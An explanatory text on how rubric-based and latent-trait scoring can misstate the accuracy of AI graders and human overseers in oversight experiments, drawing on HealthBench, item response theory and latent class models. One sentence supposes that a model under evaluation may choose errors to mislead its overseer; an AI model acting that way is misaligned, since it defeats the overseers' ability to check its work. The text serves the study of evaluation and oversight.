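The rule for combining criteria into a score can change the result of an experiment. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) had former consultants grade reports by three AI agents on 70 tasks. Each report got about 15 yes-or-no checks and a grade from 0 to 3 on each of five broader criteria. When the two parts were averaged, OpenAI's o3 beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 11 points out of 100. When any grade of 0 reduced the whole score to 0, the lead grew to 23 points. When a report had to pass 80% of the checks and average 2.5 on the grades, with no zeros, 15.7% of o3's reports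 and 12.9% of Claude's qualified, a difference well within noise.

### HealthBench

The best-known physician-written rubrics are in *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 health conversations, usually about 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. An answer might gain 7 for explaining that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or lose 8 for advising a double dose of warfarin after a missed one. The language model GPT-4.1 decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is a weighted sum of the results.

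In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used these rubrics to grade the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. The summaries earned 38% of the available points overall, with 54% on accuracy criteria and 22% on completeness criteria. A short answer with no errors can therefore score poorly. Longer answers have an advantage, as they do with matching, and the later *HealthBench Professional* adjusts its scores for length.

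A rubric score can go wrong in four ways. The criteria may omit something important, the grader may misjudge individual criteria, those errors may occur together, and the rule for combining the criteria may not match what experts mean by a correct answer.

### Criteria that omit what matters

An error lowers the score only if some criterion covers it. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding a single medical error to an otherwise unchanged answer and grading both versions with the same rubric. The errors included missed contraindications and wrong doses, one of them a hundredfold overdose. Twelve clinical reviewers checked 117 of the answer pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. On *HealthBench* and two other medical benchmarks, the two versions often got the same score.

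Criteria about specific facts catch the most errors. On a separate set of 490 pairs of true and false medical answers, Farrow and colleagues measured how often the true answer scored higher, counting ties as half. For the hardest pairs, removing the fact-checking criteria cut this rate from 0.79 to 0.66, mainly because ties rose from 4% to 39%. Writing such criteria requires anticipating the error, which is difficult when the model choosing the error may be trying to mislead the overseer. Criteria aimed at known types of error helped, but they also flagged some of the original answers.

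Suppose a fifth of wrong answers are wrong only in ways no criterion covers. Then even a grader who applies every criterion correctly has a specificity of at most 0.80. Comparing the grader with experts one criterion at a time won't reveal the missing criteria, just as testing a matcher for equivalence doesn't reveal gaps in the references. To find them, the experimenter needs experts who judge whole answers without looking at the rubric.

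Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, asked five language models to look for faults in the rubrics of *HealthBench Professional*. In 89% of the 525 conversations, most of the models found that the rubric was missing a criterion. But the models agreed poorly about which rubrics had which faults, so the figure is only a rough guide.

Some criteria are wrong, or wrong for the place where the answer will be used. For *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 *HealthBench* conversations for Japan with physicians' help. More than a third of the problems they fixed during quality control came from the original rubrics. One criterion deducted 8 points for giving good first-aid instructions, and one rubric both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping the same medication. In a case about chest pain, the translated rubric required Brazilian emergency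 numbers. An answer that told the user to call 119, the correct number in Japan, scored 0.51 with the translated rubric and 0.84 with the adapted one.

### Wrong verdicts on single criteria

The usual check on a grader is to compare its verdicts with those of physicians. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the original *HealthBench* check on 3,000 examples and measured agreement by macro-F1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against physicians, who scored 0.681 against each other. Hisada and colleagues tested nine newer graders on 997 verdicts, and the graders scored from 0.795 to 0.851, compared with 0.756 between physicians.

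These results don't show that the newer graders are better than physicians. Hisada and colleagues compared the graders with labels that a group had settled after reviewing disagreements, but compared each physician with another physician, who also makes mistakes. The physicians gave the same verdict 75.6% of the time. If they are equally accurate and err independently, each is about 86% accurate by the earlier yes-or-no formula, since 0.86² + 0.14² is about 0.76. On those assumptions, the best grader is about as accurate as one physician.

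*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses a fairer comparison. Three senior physicians judged the same answers, and the researchers scored each physician against the shared verdict of the other two. A fourth physician decided when those two disagreed.

Average agreement also hides large differences between criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, built software that sends each criterion to the grader in a separate request, and tested it on three kinds of task:

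- In college chemistry, Gemini 3 Flash gave the right verdict on 78.0% of 819 decisions, and on 80.7% after seeing five graded examples.
- For chatbot replies, it was right about factual accuracy 87% of the time. On four criteria with graded scales, such as helpfulness, it chose the exact grade only 38% to 58% of the time. It also noticed 70% of the replies that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long.
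- For research reports, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 78.5% of verdicts. Cohen's κ, which subtracts chance agreement much as Scott's π does, was 0.53. They disagreed on 28% of criteria about critical analysis, but on only about 15% of those about listing items or going into depth.

Gemini graded more leniently than Claude. It gave reports by OpenAI's research agent an average score of 0.77, while Claude gave the same reports 0.62. An experimenter who used a different grader for each of two oversight protocols could easily mistake that gap for an effect of the protocol.

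More specific criteria may reduce such disagreements. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (Tang, Ambrose and Cheng, 2026), four instructors and GPT-4o scored handwritten physics answers. Their scores were more consistent when they used a checklist of individual steps than when they gave overall ratings of six skills. However, the study used only ten answers for each rubric, and the two sets of answers were different. The instructors and the model agreed least on partly correct answers. Overseers working at the edge of their ability probably give many answers of this kind.

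### When errors occur together

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria, a correct answer must satisfy all of them, and the grader gets each criterion wrong 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, a fully correct answer passes with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the grader is always wrong about either all ten criteria or none, the answer passes 95% of the time. If the grader never makes more than one error per answer, it passes 50% of the time. The error rate on each criterion is the same in all three cases, so that rate alone doesn't determine the error rate of the final verdict.

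Lowering the pass mark protects correct answers from independent errors, but it also lets through more answers that really do have gaps.

| Criteria needed to pass | Fully correct answer passes: independent errors | Fully correct answer passes: errors together | Answer missing two criteria passes: independent errors | Answer missing two criteria passes: errors together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 60% | 95% | 0.2% | 0% |
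| 9 | 91% | 95% | 7% | 0% |
| 8 | 99% | 95% | 69% | 95% |

Correlated errors cause fewer correct answers to fail than independent errors do when an answer must meet all ten criteria, but more when it needs to meet only eight. An experimenter therefore can't assume that correlated errors always make the final verdict worse.

Reports also tend to meet or miss many criteria together. Gemini's reports met 58% of their criteria on average. If each report had about 15 independent and equally hard criteria, only about 0.03% of reports would meet them all, but 14.3% did. Some reports were good throughout and others failed almost everything. Asthana and colleagues write that the chance of meeting every criterion falls exponentially as the number of criteria grows, which would be true if the criteria were independent.

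### Composite reference standards in medicine

Medical researchers have long combined several imperfect tests into one verdict, called a composite reference standard. A common rule classifies a patient as ill if any test is positive. A rubric that requires an answer to meet every criterion works the same way, since it classifies the answer as wrong if any criterion fails.

Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues (2016) analysed this rule in *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies*, with chlamydia testing as their example. Each additional test catches more ill patients but also adds false alarms, unless every test has perfect specificity. Suppose, for example, 10% of patients are ill and each test has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, with independent errors.

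| | One test | Three tests, any positive |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the reference | 80% | 99% |
| Specificity of the reference | 95% | 86% |
| Patients classed as ill | 12.5% | 22.8% |
| Apparent sensitivity of a perfect new test | 64% | 44% |
| Apparent specificity of a perfect new test | 98% | 99.9% |

Adding two tests makes a perfect new test look much worse at finding ill patients, because more than half of the patients the composite classes as ill are healthy. Schiller and colleagues also show that a new test can look better than it is when it shares errors with the composite. They conclude that such a composite isn't guaranteed to improve on a single imperfect test, and favour statistical models that use the individual test results.

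The same biases arise when an overseer accepts or rejects a model's solutions and a rubric determines which solutions were correct. A rubric with many criteria and a strict grader will class many sound solutions as faulty, and an overseer who rightly accepts them will look careless. If the overseer's AI assistant and the grader miss the same faults, the overseer will look more accurate than they are. Unlike tests for chlamydia, which all look for the same infection, criteria cover different parts of an answer, so dropping some to avoid false alarms leaves those parts unchecked.

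### Zhu's constructed answers

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) avoided the problem of fallible experts by constructing answers whose contents were known in advance. The dataset had 210 short answers to 15 science questions, and each question had a checklist of ten elements. Each answer contained a random selection of the elements, and each missing element had a 65% chance of being replaced by a sentence making a different claim about the same topic. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers and returned a usable verdict on all ten elements for 180 of them.

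The grader was wrong on 4.7% of verdicts, almost always because it was too lenient. It marked 10.4% of absent elements as present and 0.1% of present elements as absent. In one answer about refrigerators, for example, it marked the expansion valve as present though the answer never mentioned one. On average, it credited answers with 0.46 elements too many.

The errors also clustered. The variance of the number of errors per answer was 0.72, but it would have been 0.47 if the errors had been independent. Part of the clustering came from a few difficult checklist items. Five of the 130 items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting those five might remove many of the errors. But differences between items could not explain all of the extra variance, so the errors also clustered in particular answers.

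Zhu then tested a statistic that seems to measure a grader's reliability without gold labels. Internal consistency, measured here by the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, describes how strongly the criteria rise and fall together across answers. For *K* criteria with an average correlation of *r* between pairs, it is approximately

*K r* / (1 + (*K* − 1) *r*)

The average correlation in the true labels was 0.098, which gives an internal consistency of about 0.98/1.88 = 0.52. The exact formula gives 0.5223 for the grader's verdicts and 0.5231 for the true labels. A perfect grader would therefore have scored almost the same, so the low figure does not show that the grader was unreliable. The figure is low because the elements in each answer were chosen nearly at random, so an answer that contains one element is only slightly more likely to contain another.

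The close match is partly luck. Independent errors at the grader's measured rates would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47, but the clustering raised it back up. In simulations with the error rate fixed at 4.7%, Zhu moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68 by varying only how much the answers differed in quality. Internal consistency therefore can't replace gold labels as a check on the grader.

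The grader's final verdicts were right 96% of the time with a pass mark of four elements, 93% with five, 90% with six and 92% with seven. With a pass mark of all ten, the grader passed nine answers, but only six answers were complete. So at least a third of the answers it passed were incomplete, even though more than 95% of its verdicts on individual elements were right.

Zhu's error rates also show how a protocol could appear to improve accuracy without doing so. Suppose all ten criteria are necessary, half of an overseer's answers are fully correct, and the grader's errors are independent. If each wrong answer misses three criteria, almost none pass, and the overseer scores 49.6%. If each wrong answer misses only one criterion under a second protocol, about a tenth of them pass, and the score rises to 54.7% even though still only half the answers are correct. A single specificity for the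 final verdict won't fit both protocols, because the grader is more likely to pass a wrong answer that misses fewer criteria.

An average of the criteria is easier to correct, because it doesn't depend on whether errors occur together. The grader credited the answers with 59.7% of the elements on average. Rogan and Gladen's formula gives

(0.597 − 0.104) / (0.999 − 0.104) = 0.551

which is the true share. The match is no surprise, since the error rates came from the same answers, but clustering didn't get in the way. For a weighted sum, the experimenter can correct each criterion separately and then apply the weights, provided that no individual score gets cut off at 0 or 1.

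Real rubrics are probably harder to apply than Zhu's checklists. Different answers to a question repeated sentences word for word, so the grader mostly had to detect a sentence instead of interpreting an argument. The study also tested only one grader, and the 30 answers without usable verdicts may have differed from the rest.

### Halo effects

One reason verdicts err together is the halo effect, where a grader's overall impression of an answer affects its scores on separate criteria. A well-written explanation of the bridge collapse might get credit for a step it skips.

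Halo is difficult to detect because good answers tend to be good in several ways. In the consulting study by Asthana and colleagues, correlations between the five graded criteria ranged from 0.45, between factual accuracy and presentation, to 0.74, between factual accuracy and correct calculations. Because these are correlations between scores rather than errors, they could come from halo, real differences between reports, or both.

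Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to separate the two by looking at the correlations left over after a statistical model accounted for the quality of each essay and the strictness of each grader. Twelve language models graded 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. When models and humans were compared on the same essays and criteria, the median leftover correlation for the models was 0.19 on one set of essays and 0.37 on another. The two human graders had 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set, and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. The models had seemed to show at least as much halo as trained human graders in an initial comparison, which used different essays and criteria for the two groups.

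Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, partly because the estimates depend heavily on the statistical model. The same human graders had leftover correlations of only 0.00 to 0.26 when the model included no AI graders. For now, there is no credible evidence that language models show more halo than trained people.

When six of the models graded each criterion in a separate request, the leftover correlation fell for five of them, and the median across the six fell from 0.31 to 0.16. *Autorubric* separates the criteria by default for this reason. The essay criteria had several grades each, so the effect on yes-or-no verdicts may differ. Separate requests won't remove errors caused by a gap in the grader's knowledge, since the same gap can affect every criterion on a topic.

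### When the combining rule misstates correctness

The final score can be wrong even when the criteria are complete and every verdict is correct. Dixit and Hosseini studied criteria that bundle several requirements. Some give full points for meeting "at least one of the following", and others only for meeting "all of the following". They split each bundle into separate criteria, divided the points equally, and graded the same answers again.

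Splitting the "at least one" bundles lowered scores by 8 to 16 points out of 100 on the conversations that contained them, because an answer with one of the listed items no longer got full credit. Splitting the "all" bundles raised scores by 19 points, because answers could now get partial credit. The ranking of six models didn't change. The effects reverse for penalties. On a mental health benchmark where most of the "at least one" bundles were penalties, splitting both kinds of bundle raised most models' scores slightly.

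Dixit and Hosseini recommend separate criteria, but they acknowledge that the physician may have intended the original wording. In oversight experiments, such wording will often be intended. If flutter and the shallow deck are both acceptable explanations of the collapse, a criterion that accepts either one is correct. Splitting it would give half marks to an overseer who gave one right answer, and would bring back the problem that a single reference answer causes.

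Weights can also make a score a poor measure of correctness. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, compared the weights in expert-written rubrics with the importance that a simulated panel of five experts, all played by a language model, gave to each criterion. In 10 of the 48 rubrics that they could score, the less essential criteria tended to carry more points. They also found that an answer failing only the essential criterion with the least weight could keep 95% of the score on average, enough to clear a pass mark of 90%. Human experts might rank the criteria differently, but any long rubric that spreads its points thinly can give a high score to an answer that fails an essential criterion. Estimating the weights with an item response model, one of the methods for continuous scales in the next section, wouldn't necessarily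 fix this, because a criterion can be essential without being good at separating strong answers from weak ones.

An experimenter can find out whether scoring errors come from the rubric or the grader by having experts label the same sample twice. The experts first judge each answer as a whole, before seeing the rubric, and then judge it on each criterion. Combining their criterion verdicts by the rubric's rule should reproduce their whole-answer verdicts. If it doesn't, the criteria or the rule needs changing, and a better grader won't help. If it does, but the grader's criterion verdicts lead to different results, the errors come from the grader.

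## Placing answers on a continuous scale of quality

Many answers, such as explanations of why the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed, are better or worse than one another rather than simply right or wrong. A latent trait model gives each answer an unobserved position on a continuous scale and treats graders' verdicts as noisy evidence of that position. These models come mostly from educational testing, where they are called item response theory and are used to measure students' ability from their answers to exam questions. Here the answer takes the place of the student, and the rubric's criteria take the place of the exam questions.

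### From verdicts to a position

Let *z* be the quality of an answer. Each criterion has a difficulty *b*, the quality at which an answer has an even chance of satisfying it, and a discrimination *a*, which sets how sharply that chance rises around *b*. Then

chance of satisfying the criterion = *F*(*a*(*z* − *b*))

where *F* is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 at zero. Statisticians use either the cumulative normal curve, written Φ, or the logistic curve, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). They usually fix the scale so that quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

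Suppose that in the bridge rubric, the criterion "the wind set the deck twisting" is easy (*b* = −1, *a* = 1), while "the twisting drew more energy from the wind" is hard and discriminates sharply (*b* = 1, *a* = 2). With the normal curve, an average answer satisfies the easy criterion 84% of the time and the hard one 2% of the time. An answer of quality 1 satisfies the easy criterion 98% of the time and the hard one 50% of the time.

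The model estimates an answer's quality from the verdicts. For each possible *z*, it multiplies the probabilities of the observed verdicts together, then multiplies the result by the height of the bell curve at *z*, since extreme qualities are rare. The estimate is the *z* with the largest product. Multiplying the probabilities again assumes conditional independence, but now given the answer's quality, so the model can account for good answers' tendency to satisfy many criteria at once.

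Two answers that pass the same number of criteria can get different quality estimates. For example, if three criteria have equal discrimination and difficulties of −1, 0 and 2, an answer that satisfies the two easier criteria gets an estimated quality of 0.50, while one that satisfies the easiest and the hardest gets 0.66. The second estimate is higher because a poor answer is very unlikely to pass the hardest criterion. With the logistic curve, both answers would get the same estimate.

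This feature of the normal curve is risky if the grader is lenient. Zhu's grader credited about 10% of the elements that an answer lacked, so some surprising passes on hard criteria will be mistakes, and these passes raise the estimate most. The two-parameter model doesn't allow for such mistakes, because it assumes that the chance of a pass falls to zero for very poor answers. For multiple-choice questions that students can guess, test designers add a third parameter that sets a minimum chance of a pass, and a lenient grader calls for the same parameter.

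### How much each criterion should count

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) uses this model to train language models with reinforcement learning. A grader checks each answer against a rubric, and the results must be combined into a single reward, usually a weighted sum of the satisfied criteria. Yazdani and colleagues instead use the answer's estimated quality as the reward, with a small network that predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from the criterion's text.

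They prove that, under the normal curve, no fixed set of weights is best at every level of quality once two criteria differ in difficulty or discrimination. By "best" they mean the largest signal-to-noise ratio, which is the square of how fast the expected score rises with quality, divided by the variance of the score. The best weight for a criterion is proportional to

*a* φ(*u*) / [*P*(1 − *P*)]

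where *u* = *a*(*z* − *b*), *P* is the chance of a pass and φ is the height of the bell curve. This expression changes with *z*. For two criteria with *a* = 1 and difficulties of 0 and 2, the harder one should count about 1.5 times as much as the easier one among answers of quality 0. Among answers of quality 2, the easier one should count 1.5 times as much, because failing it is now the surprising result. Under the logistic curve the expression reduces to *a*, so fixed weights equal to the discriminations are best everywhere.

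The theorem doesn't show how much fixed weights reduce the signal-to-noise ratio. In this example, equal weights achieve 98% of the best possible ratio at quality 0. Differences in discrimination matter more. If two criteria both have a difficulty of 0 but one discriminates twice as sharply, equal weights achieve only 90%, but fixed weights proportional to *a* achieve 100%.

The experimental gains are also modest. When Qwen3.5-4B was trained with the new reward, the average share of satisfied criteria on four datasets was 1.7 percentage points higher than with the weighted sum. For two other models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each condition had only one training run, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

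Yazdani and colleagues also ran a test that is more informative about measurement, in which they hid one verdict at a time and predicted it from the others. Across all answers and criteria, the latent trait model ranked a satisfied criterion above an unsatisfied one 79.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% when they used only the share of other criteria satisfied. But most of that advantage came from accounting for which criteria are hard. When the researchers compared answers on the same criterion, both methods scored 65.8%. An experimenter who only wants to rank answers to one question may therefore gain little from the more elaborate model.

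They also checked the independence assumption. Estimated quality explained between 72.8% and 85.3% of the dependence between pairs of verdicts, measured by how much one verdict reveals about the other. The remaining dependence was concentrated among criteria with similar wording. Two criteria that ask for nearly the same thing provide little more evidence than one, but the model counts them as separate evidence, which makes its estimates overconfident.

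The latent trait score held up better than the plain share when the researchers added artificial errors that affected only some of the criteria. The plain share did better when the grader was more lenient towards longer answers.

The model can reduce the amount of grading. A verdict is most informative when the criterion's difficulty is close to the answer's quality, so a grader can check the most informative criteria first and update the quality estimate after each one. When the grader checked half the criteria this way, training results stayed within 0.1 points of those from the weighted sum of all criteria.

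### Grades and strict graders

Graders often give grades instead of yes-or-no verdicts. The graded response model handles these with one threshold for each step up the scale:

chance of grade *k* or higher = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*z* − *b*ₖ)))

The chance of getting exactly grade 3 is the chance of 3 or higher minus the chance of 4 or higher. If *a* = 2 and the thresholds for grades 2 to 5 are −2, −1, 0.5 and 1.5, an average answer has an 88% chance of at least a 3 and a 27% chance of at least a 4, so it gets a 3 about 61% of the time. The thresholds can be unevenly spaced, so a step from 1 to 2 needn't represent the same change in quality as a step from 4 to 5.

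Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use this model to check language models as graders before comparing them with people. Each grader rates the same material under four versions of its prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. Every version has its own discrimination and thresholds, but an item's quality is the same under all four. Choi and colleagues then calculate

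reliability = variance of the estimated qualities / (that variance + average uncertainty of the estimates)

and require at least 0.7. They also require the spread of qualities within each grade to vary by less than 10% across prompts.

A grader can pass both checks and still measure the wrong thing. If it gives long answers higher scores under all four prompts, the estimated quality will partly reflect length. The reliability figure also depends on how much the answers differ in quality, which was Zhu's objection to internal consistency. For graders that pass, Choi and colleagues compare the range and distribution of the estimated qualities with those from human ratings. Neither comparison matches the two estimates for each answer, so a grader that ranked answers in the opposite order from humans could do well on both. An experimenter should also compute the rank correlation between the two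 sets of estimates.

The many-facet Rasch model puts graders on the scale too. It describes the choice between two adjacent grades:

log(chance of grade *k* / chance of grade *k* − 1) = quality − criterion difficulty − grader severity − threshold *k*

For an answer of quality 1, with difficulty and threshold both 0, a grader of severity −0.5 chooses the higher of the two grades 82% of the time, and a grader of severity 0.5 chooses it 62% of the time. Subtracting severity could remove much of the gap that Rao and Callison-Burch found between Gemini and Claude. The two graders must grade some of the same answers, though, because if each graded only one oversight protocol, the model couldn't separate a grader's leniency from the protocol's quality.

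Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, fitted this model to ratings of how hateful social media comments are. Earlier, 11,143 human annotators had established a scale for these comments using ten questions. On that scale, all nine language models in the main comparison were less severe than the median human, meaning they gave higher hatefulness ratings more readily. In a larger set of 33, more capable models tended to be more severe.

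A single severity per grader wasn't enough to describe how the graders differed. The models were more likely than expected to rate a comment as hate speech, but often less likely to rate it as dehumanising people or calling for violence. Reversing the order of the questions made four models significantly stricter. GPT-OSS 120B shifted the most, with its odds of choosing the higher of two adjacent ratings falling by almost half.

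The thresholds also showed that the graders sometimes didn't use the scale as its designers intended. If the threshold for a 4 lies below the threshold for a 3, then 3 is never the most likely rating. This happened on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. Agreement alone would have hidden the problem, because the models agreed closely on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The graded response model wouldn't have shown it either, because it forces the thresholds into order.

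When the Rasch model fits badly, its supporters revise the questions or the grades instead of adding parameters. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest merging grades that graders can't tell apart. For the bridge, that might mean replacing a ten-point scale with "poor", "adequate" and "good".

### What replaces accuracy

A continuous scale has no fixed set of correct answers for calculating an overseer's accuracy. When the overseer grades other people's answers, severity describes one kind of error, but a grader with average severity can still be very inconsistent.

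Concordance is the probability that an overseer rates the truly better of two randomly chosen answers higher, with ties counting as half. The biostatistician Nancy Obuchowski proposed it in 2006 for medical tests whose gold standard is a continuous measurement. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and an overseer's ratings add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the concordance is 85.2%. An overseer's severity doesn't affect concordance, because deducting the same amount from every answer leaves their order unchanged.

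To measure the share of correct verdicts, experimenters must choose a cut and count how often the overseer puts an answer on the right side of it. With a cut at 0, the same overseer is right 85.2% of the time. This matches the concordance because both figures depend only on the correlation between ratings and quality when the cut is in the middle.

That accuracy depends on the set of answers as well as the overseer. The overseer is right 58% of the time for an answer 0.1 above the cut and 98% of the time for an answer a full unit above it. If the answers varied half as much in quality, overall accuracy would fall to 75%, even though the overseer's ratings would be just as precise. Moving the cut to 1 raises accuracy to 90%, with a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 93%. Error rates from a calibration set therefore apply only to answers with a similar spread of quality around the same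 cut.

Positive and negative results on medical tests also usually come from dividing a continuous quantity, such as parasite load, so it isn't always clear who is "truly infected" (Keddie, 2024).

When the overseer writes the answers, the equivalent of accuracy is the share of answers whose quality is above the cut. Counting the estimated qualities above the cut gives the wrong share. In the example, 15.9% of the answers are truly above a cut of 1. If one grader rates them with the same noise of 0.5, 18.6% of the ratings exceed 1, because noise spreads the ratings out. Only 13.2% of the model's own estimates exceed 1, because the model pulls uncertain ones towards the average. The experimenter should instead calculate the probability that each answer's quality is above the cut and average these probabilities, which gives 15.9% if the model is right.

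### Fitting two classes to a continuous truth

Suppose an experimenter fits the standard latent class model anyway. Quality is standard normal, and three raters each perceive it with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 0.5. Each rater accepts an answer if its perceived quality is above 0. As before, each rater is right 85.2% of the time.

Within the class of good answers, the raters' errors are no longer independent, because most occur on answers just above the cutoff, which are hard for every rater to judge. Two raters both reject a good answer 4.5% of the time, compared with the 2.2% expected if their errors were independent.

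The covariance between two raters' verdicts is 0.148, and half the answers are good. The three-rater formula gives *J*² = 0.148 / 0.25 = 0.59, so *J* is 0.768 and the estimated accuracy is 88.4%. The raters' error rate is 14.8%, but the estimated rate is 11.6%. As with the hearing tests, the estimate is too low because some of the raters' shared difficulty is counted as accuracy.

Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, builds on a result by John Uebersax to explain why the bias so often goes in this direction. The model's two classes are the groups that best explain the agreement between raters, and they may differ from the true classes. Some truly good answers end up in the model's "bad" class, where raters usually say no. The true rate of wrongly rejecting good answers is therefore a weighted average of the model's low error rate and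 the much higher rejection rate in the "bad" class. In the example, having 4% of good answers in the wrong class accounts for the whole gap, since 0.96 × 11.6% + 0.04 × 88.4% is about 14.7%.

Spencer's proof requires two conditions. The first is that raters do no worse than chance at identifying the model's classes. The second is that, among answers in the same model class, the raters' verdicts are unrelated to the true class. If some outside factor affects the verdicts, the second condition can fail and the bias can reverse.

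A survey of 954 University of Maryland graduates, which Spencer takes from earlier work, shows how large the bias can be. The survey asked about bad grades in three ways, and the university's records showed who had received a D or an F. Of the graduates who had received one, 26% said they never had when asked directly. The latent class model estimated this figure at 2%. People who forgot or concealed a bad grade probably did so on more than one question, and the model treated their consistent answers as accurate.

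Spencer calls the gap between the model's class and the true class "invalidity", and separates it from sampling error and from errors in the statistical model. A larger sample doesn't reduce invalidity. Its size depends on what the experimenter means by the truth. In a criminal trial, the correct verdict could depend on whether the defendant committed the crime or on whether the evidence proves it, and a rater's error rate will differ between the two definitions. Similarly, a proof that reaches a true conclusion by a faulty argument could count as correct or incorrect, depending on whether the experimenter is judging the conclusion or the argument.

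#### Models that fit alike

Data from three raters can't reveal that the two-class model is wrong, but in this example adding a fourth rater can. The first row of the table shows how often four such raters split in each way, and the second shows what the two-class model predicts if raters are 88.4% accurate. The model predicts far too few even splits, and a few hundred answers would be enough to detect this.

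| | All four agree | Three against one | Two against two | Raters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous quality, cut at 0 | 62.8% | 25.9% | 11.3% | 85.2% |
| Two classes, independent errors | 61.1% | 32.6% | 6.3% | 88.4% |
| Two classes, 44% of answers easy, raters usually right on the rest | 62.8% | 25.9% | 11.3% | 86.5% |
| Two classes, 44% of answers easy, raters usually wrong on the rest | 62.8% | 25.9% | 11.3% | 57.7% |

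The experimenter would then look for a model that allows errors to be related. The last two rows use a model from *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004), which assumes that raters always classify some items correctly and make independent errors on the others. With 44% of the answers in the easy group, this model reproduces the splits exactly whether the raters are right or wrong 76% of the time on the remaining answers. The raters agree equally often in both cases, and the data contain only their agreement. Requiring raters to beat chance overall doesn't rule out the second case, because they are still right 57.7% of the time across all answers.

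Albert and Dodd showed that the problem is general. Assuming the wrong kind of dependence biases estimates of accuracy, and with few tests, measures of fit may not distinguish the right kind from the wrong one. According to Erosheva and Joutard's *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard*, they recommended reporting the range of estimates from several models. In the example, that range would have to run from 58% to 88%.

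A few gold labels would quickly narrow the range. With 50, an experimenter could easily tell 58% from 85%. Albert and Dodd reached a similar conclusion in a follow-up paper. According to a summary by the NIH, the US medical research agency, even a small percentage of gold-standard results made their estimates insensitive to the assumed dependence.

A third class of items can bias the estimates as badly as a continuous truth can. Schofield, Maze and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of latent class models for diagnostic testing*, studied tests for leptospirosis, a bacterial infection, in Tanzania. They fitted the two-state model to situations with more than two true states. The estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence were badly biased, and routine checks of fit couldn't reliably detect the extra states. Borderline answers, which an expert could reasonably accept or reject,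 are one such extra state.

The direction of the bias varies. Erosheva and Joutard simulated large samples in which some patients always tested positive and others always tested negative. All four models they compared tended to underestimate sensitivity and overestimate specificity. One of the four was their own model, which lets a patient belong partly to the healthy class and partly to the diseased class, so allowing partial membership didn't by itself remove the bias.

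#### Information that a verdict discards

Cutting ratings into yes-or-no verdicts also loses information, even when the model is right. For an answer exactly at the cut, a verdict carries 64% as much information about quality as the original rating. In the example, this falls to 13% for an answer one unit away, because nearly every rater gives the same verdict, which reveals little about how good the answer is. An experimenter who wants to know whether a protocol improves answers should collect ratings and choose the cut afterwards. The lost information matters less if people will only accept or reject the answers.

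### Scales that measure something else

A continuous scale avoids forcing borderline answers into classes. Like the latent class model, though, it measures whatever the graders' ratings have in common, which may include things other than quality.

Suppose every grader's rating is the answer's quality plus 0.75 times its length plus independent noise, where quality and length are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1. The latent trait is then quality plus 0.75 times length, and its correlation with quality is 0.8. If a protocol makes answers one standard deviation longer without improving them, their scores rise by 0.6 standard deviations on the fitted scale. Adding more graders with the same preference for length makes the estimate of this trait more precise but does not remove the length bias.

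Language models can rate answers reliably and still disagree with people about their quality. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted separate Rasch models to ratings of 1,600 news summaries by eight people and by 17 small language models. The language models' scale was more reliable than the human one, at 0.95 against 0.86, but the two correlated at only 0.37. Noise explains little of this disagreement, because the standard adjustment for unreliability, which divides the correlation by the square root of 0.95 × 0.86, raises it only to 0.41.

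Some of that disagreement doesn't count against the models, since five of the eight people were crowd workers. When Cong and colleagues compared the three experts with the seven largest models, the rank correlation rose to 0.69. They also found that a single fitted scale of overall quality predicted the language models' ratings least well for consistency, the category closest to truth, which concerns whether the summary's facts match the article.

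Experimenters can add terms for known biases to the model. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) does this for MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot conversations judged by GPT-4. Their estimates imply that if two models were equally good, GPT-4 would prefer the one from its own developer about 60% of the time, and would prefer an answer that was one standard deviation longer about 54% of the time. Correcting for bias changed the relative order of about one in ten pairs of models.

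Such a correction handles only the biases that someone has thought to include, and it can overcorrect. Longer explanations of the bridge collapse may be better because they include more of the causes, and a length term would then remove some of the credit for that quality along with the bias. Katoch and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to test whether the corrected scale measures what they intend.

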